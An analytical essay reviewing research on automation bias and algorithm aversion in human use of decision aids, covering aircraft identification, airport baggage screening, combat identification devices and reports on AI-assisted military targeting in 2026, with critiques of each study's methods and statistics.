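The same problem affects the paper's measure of algorithm aversion much more. The paper reports that civilians rejected correct advice in 45.1% of cases and cadets in 44.4%, and concludes that both groups were equally averse and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the civilian figure represents 718 trials. The advice was correct in only about 796 civilian trials, and given a practice accuracy of 52%, it would have contradicted the participant's first answer in only about 380 of those. Most of the 718 "rejections" were therefore probably cases in which a participant answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer. By this measure, someone who never switched would reject correct advice in about 50% of cases even if the AI never contradicted them, so the similar percentages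 can't show how willing either group was to accept good advice.

### Does training explain the gap?

*What is Human in Judgment?* attributes the cadets' lower rate of automation bias to their military education and their training with AI, while acknowledging that it can't prove this. The evidence that cadets and civilians differ is fairly strong, because the 95% confidence intervals for their predicted rates don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians).

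The simplest alternative explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They identified 77% of the practice images correctly. Civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing, although the images were clear and there was no time limit. People who are guessing have no reason to prefer their own answer to that of an AI that seems to have been extensively tested, so it makes sense for them to follow it. Someone who can see that an aircraft has the wrong tail has a good reason to ignore the AI.

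The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy. However, the practice had only five images, far too few to measure a person's skill. If all the civilians had been equally skilled, chance alone would have given their practice scores a standard deviation of 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. About four fifths of the variance in civilians' scores was therefore noise, so adjusting for these scores removes only a small part of the effect of skill.

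The model also provides no evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than civilians on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but in the model neither this index nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If education protected them, it may have done so through general habits, such as checking an identification, or through familiarity with aircraft.

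Other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets came from a single institution. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered and completed the survey for a small course credit. They may have taken the task more seriously than people answering a commercial survey.

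One result suggests that cadets paid attention to the quality of the source. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%, using the rates in the paper's text), while civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. Such sensitivity would be useful with a real system, but it couldn't improve the cadets' accuracy here because the experimenters made the recommendations right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

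An experiment to test the effect of training would have to randomly assign cadets to receive it earlier or later, and have both groups classify enough images without AI advice to measure their skill. A condition in which cadets give a second answer without seeing any advice would also help.

### More alarms for screeners and novices

Baggage-screening experiments are more informative about the operator's decision tendency because two of them report the criterion with and without an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified airport screeners and 30 students with no screening experience. Half of each group worked alone, and the other half had an aid they could set to one of three levels: no help, a warning that the bag contained a gun or a knife, or that warning plus a red frame around the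 suspected object. The aid was 75% reliable. It never missed a bag that contained a threat, but it sometimes raised false alarms or framed a harmless object in a bag that did contain a threat.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tested 45 novices, each with and without an aid. The aid was 85% reliable, with eight false alarms and one miss in every block of 60 bags. It showed a green or red signal before each image appeared and kept the signal on the screen during the search. In both experiments, half of the images contained a gun or a knife.

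The rates in the next table are approximate because they were calculated from each group's average d′ and c for the 2019 experiment, and from the reported percentages of correct answers for the 2021 experiment.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners alone (2019) | 76% | 6% | +0.43 |
| Screeners with the aid | 84% | 9% | +0.17 |
| Students alone (2019) | 48% | 11% | +0.63 |
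| Students with the aid | 67% | 15% | +0.30 |
| Novices alone (2021) | 90% | 13% | −0.10 |
| Novices with the aid | 90% | 17% | −0.20 |

All three groups became more liberal with the aid. Since both aids raised far more false alarms than they missed threats, people moved in the direction of the aid's own errors, as uninformed participants did in the mine-detection experiment. (The discussion in Chavaillaz and colleagues' paper describes the opposite, fewer "threat" answers with the aid, but the criteria they report mean more.)

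The same kind of shift raised accuracy in one study and lowered it in the other. Chavaillaz and colleagues' participants started out conservative, and the aid brought them closer to neutral. Based on the rates in the table, accuracy rose from about 85% to 87% among screeners and from 68% to 76% among students. Rieger and colleagues' participants already leaned slightly towards "threat", and the aid pushed them further. They found no more threats than before, opened more harmless bags and were right 86% of the time instead of 88%.

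Sensitivity (d′) changed much less than the criterion. The screeners' d′ was practically the same with the aid (2.33) as without it (2.29), and the sensitivity of Rieger and colleagues' novices did not change significantly. Only the students in the 2019 experiment distinguished better between harmless and dangerous bags with the aid, with a d′ of 1.49 instead of 1.15. They had the most room to improve because their unaided sensitivity was low.

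Part of the rise in hits in the 2019 experiment may be less useful than it looks, because some people apparently followed a red frame to a harmless object and rejected a dangerous bag for the wrong reason. Participants had to click on the suspicious object before rejecting a bag, so the researchers could count how often they marked the actual weapon. Screeners with the aid rejected about 84% of the bags that contained a weapon but marked the weapon in 78%. For students, the figures were 67% and 57%. Without the aid, these gaps were smaller. At an airport, a colleague would open the rejected bag and could still find the weapon, but only by looking beyond the marked object.

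Neither experiment shows that the aid changed how people screen bags without it. In the 2019 experiment, the aided and unaided groups were different people, and the aided group was never tested without the aid afterwards. Half of Rieger and colleagues' participants worked alone after working with the aid, but the analysis pools their results with those of participants who worked alone first.

### Did the professionals follow the aid more?

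Chavaillaz and colleagues report that screeners followed the aid more than students did. When the aid flagged a bag, screeners judged it dangerous 76% of the time and students 58%. When the aid reported no target, screeners let the bag pass 96% of the time and students 88%. The researchers suggest that experience let screeners judge the aid's reliability better, and that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions while students used it as a guide.

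But screeners also agree with a correct aid more often because they recognise more weapons themselves. The unaided groups' results can be used to estimate this effect. If half of the aid's errors were false alarms, as the design implies, about 80% of the flagged bags contained a threat. Without the flag, screeners would have called about 62% of these bags dangerous and students about 41%, so the flag added about 14 percentage points for screeners and 17 for students. For unflagged bags, unaided screeners would have agreed with the aid 94% of the time and unaided students 89%, almost exactly the same rates as those who saw its verdict.

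By this estimate, professional screeners and students responded to the aid about equally strongly, and almost entirely to its alarms. The estimate is rough because it compares different people and because Chavaillaz and colleagues left out three screeners who never switched the aid on. Still, the screeners' higher agreement with the aid is poor evidence that they trusted it more, and they did not rate it significantly more trustworthy than the students did.

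The same figures imply that screeners and students both rejected about a quarter of the harmless bags that the aid flagged. Without the aid, screeners rejected 6% of harmless bags and students 11%. False alarms therefore affected professional screeners too, at least in searches for guns and knives, which are among the easier items for a screener to recognise.

### Shorter searches and less time

Rieger and colleagues also recorded how much of each bag people looked at. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then only what lay inside a small window that they moved with the mouse. With the aid, they ended their searches of harmless bags earlier and uncovered less of the image, which is consistent with treating a "no threat" label as a reason to stop looking. This did not measurably lower the hit rate, because the aid missed only one threat in each block, near the end. Stopping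 early would be more dangerous with an aid that missed more threats.

Half of the participants had 10 seconds for each bag and the other half had 5. Those with less time were right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the others, mostly because they missed more threats. Their criterion was also more conservative (−0.05 against −0.24). However, the software counted an unanswered bag as "no threat", so participants who ran out of time appeared more conservative without having decided anything. Random labels for unfinished objects distorted the error rates in the air-defence simulation in a similar way. The published figures don't separate unanswered bags from real decisions.

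Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied more on the aid under time pressure. The aid made about the same difference when participants had 5 seconds as when they had 10. In earlier experiments, people did follow an aid more when they were short of time, but Rieger and colleagues suggest that the pressure in those experiments was much stronger. Their participants also had little to gain by following the aid, since they were more accurate without it than the aid was by itself.

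Participants could also learn from experience where to expect weapons, because 70% of the weapons in each half of the experiment were in the same quarter of the image. They found weapons there faster, after uncovering less of the bag. With 10 seconds to search, they were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points less accurate when it was outside that quarter. An expectation that saves time can therefore cause misses when there is too little time to check the rest of the bag, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy when there is enough. An aid that draws a frame around a suspected object could have a similar effect, although the aid in this experiment never indicated a location.

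### How an alarm expresses doubt

An aid can also display its level of confidence, which in theory should help the operator. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students searched simulated subway baggage with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Thirty percent of the images contained a forbidden item. In one block, the system displayed only "Danger" or "Safe". In another, it could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe" when its confidence was lower.

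With the two-message alarm, operators' sensitivity (d′) rose with the system's reliability, from about 1.8 at the lowest level to 2.4 and then 2.8. With the four-message alarm, sensitivity was highest with the 80% reliable system and lowest with the 90% reliable one. Operators using the 90% system had a d′ of only 1.87, below the 2.56 of the system alone. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable systems and simple alarms suit more reliable ones.

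The evidence for this recommendation is weak. Zhou recruited 21 people but analysed only 18, six at each level of reliability, and explains just one of the three exclusions, a participant who did worse than the system. The interaction between reliability and type of alarm was significant (p = 0.007), but the two alarms differed significantly only at 90% reliability, where two or three confused participants could have produced much of the difference. The students also knew the system's overall reliability, which may have made the extra messages harder to interpret. They could have taken "possible safe" from a system that is right 90% of the time as either a serious doubt or a formality.

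Every participant in the experiment worked with the system, so the results can't show what the advice changed. Zhou reports that people with the 70% system did about 70% better than the system alone, which was the weaker partner. Zhou estimates that most participants would have had a d′ of about 2 by themselves, and if that is right, the pair's 1.8 was worse than the person alone. The paper also gives no hit rates, false-alarm rates or criteria, so even a large change in the students' tendency to favor one answer would not be visible in its results.

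In a third block, the system removed the "Safe" images and showed operators only the suspicious ones. Students working with the 90% system rated it more reliable in this form than with either alarm. That system would hide three of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images, and operators cannot correct these errors because they never see the images.

### When "unknown" may mean a friend

Combat identification devices give soldiers a different kind of incomplete advice. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the device reports "unknown", because the figure could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder isn't working. The soldier then has to judge how likely the figure is to be an enemy.

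How far an operator should lower the criterion after an "unknown" depends on how often friendly transponders fail. If half of the figures are enemies, who never answer, and 20% of friendly transponders fail, a figure that comes back "unknown" is five times as likely to be an enemy as a friend. A neutral operator with Operator A's sensitivity of 1.37 should then lower the criterion by ln(5)/1.37, or 1.17. If half of the friendly transponders fail, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the criterion should fall by 0.51. A soldier who doesn't know the failure rate can't tell which adjustment is right, and too large a shift leads to shots at friends.

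Wang, Jamieson and Hollands therefore tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable the device is. They measured reliance by the change in response bias. A person who relies more on "unknown" becomes more willing to call the figure an enemy. Information about reliability helped people adjust their reliance to the device. Results with other automated aids have been less consistent. In some experiments, operators did not trust or depend on the aid even when it displayed how likely it was to be right.

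Operators who know about an aid's weakness also can't always compensate for it. In a simulation in which participants played an infantry soldier and had to shoot only enemies, an identification aid improved performance. One version showed the positions of friendly soldiers on a display. When the experimenters delayed its updates by ten seconds, most of the benefit disappeared, whether or not participants knew about the delay. An operator can use a known failure rate to decide how far to move the cutoff, but to correct for a known delay, the operator would have to work out where each soldier has gone in the meantime.

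In a simulation of aided target recognition, people relied more on the aid, and less on their usual cautious answer, when targets were far away and harder to see. This agrees with the contingent criterion model, in which advice should count for more when the operator's own evidence is poor.

### Two shootdowns

Accidents are often cited as proof that operators trust machines too much or too little. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew, under extreme stress, rejected correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system. That term may not fit, because correct readings of an aircraft's movements are not a recommended label. A crew that misreads or disbelieves the readings makes an error about the evidence, which it could also make without an adviser.

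In the opposite example, from 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles brought down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error by the automated aid and was made worse by an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Automation bias may have played a part, but so did the organisation, since a crew that follows standing procedure can act on a wrong label without placing unusual trust in it.

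Such incidents show that both kinds of error can kill, but they can't be used to measure a shift in anyone's decision tendency. An inquiry can establish what a crew saw and did on one occasion, but not how often the same crew would have fired without the system, or how many wrong labels other crews rejected on uneventful days. Incidents also get attention because they ended badly. If advice corrected 300 mistakes in 10,000 identifications and caused 50 new ones, the public might hear about several of the 50 and none of the 300.

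### Military targeting in 2026

Reports from the war between the United States and Iran have the same limits. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises several. CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error.

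Keating considers this a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but he also notes that the CNN report doesn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst might have accepted a wrong answer without checking it, or might have already suspected the ship and taken the AI's answer as confirmation. The AI might have made up a fact or repeated a false one from its sources. Only some of these possibilities involve an operator giving too much weight to a recommendation.

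On the first day of the war, the bombing of an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, the American military's AI command system, although Maven's exact role remains in dispute. If the people who approved the strike used the same outdated data, their agreement with the system was not an independent check, and even an operator who gave the recommendation the right weight could have approved the target.

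The sources also disagree about how much individual judgment operators exercise. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas. According to the report, personnel often acted as a rubber stamp for Lavender even though it was wrong up to 10% of the time. According to later reporting cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, official policy set the decisive cutoff, not any operator's habit. A high approval rate could then mean that operators were obeying orders, trusted the system too much, or agreed with it after looking at the evidence.

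The reporting establishes that AI systems now help select targets quickly and on a large scale. According to Keating, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in an attack that Maven made possible. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that targeting may become too fast for people to verify, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The concern is reasonable, since an operator with less time has less evidence of their own. But we can't tell from the number of strikes how long anyone spent on a target, how many recommendations they rejected, or which targets they would have chosen without the system. Researchers could find the first two in military records, but to learn the third they would need operators to classify some targets before seeing what the system recommends.
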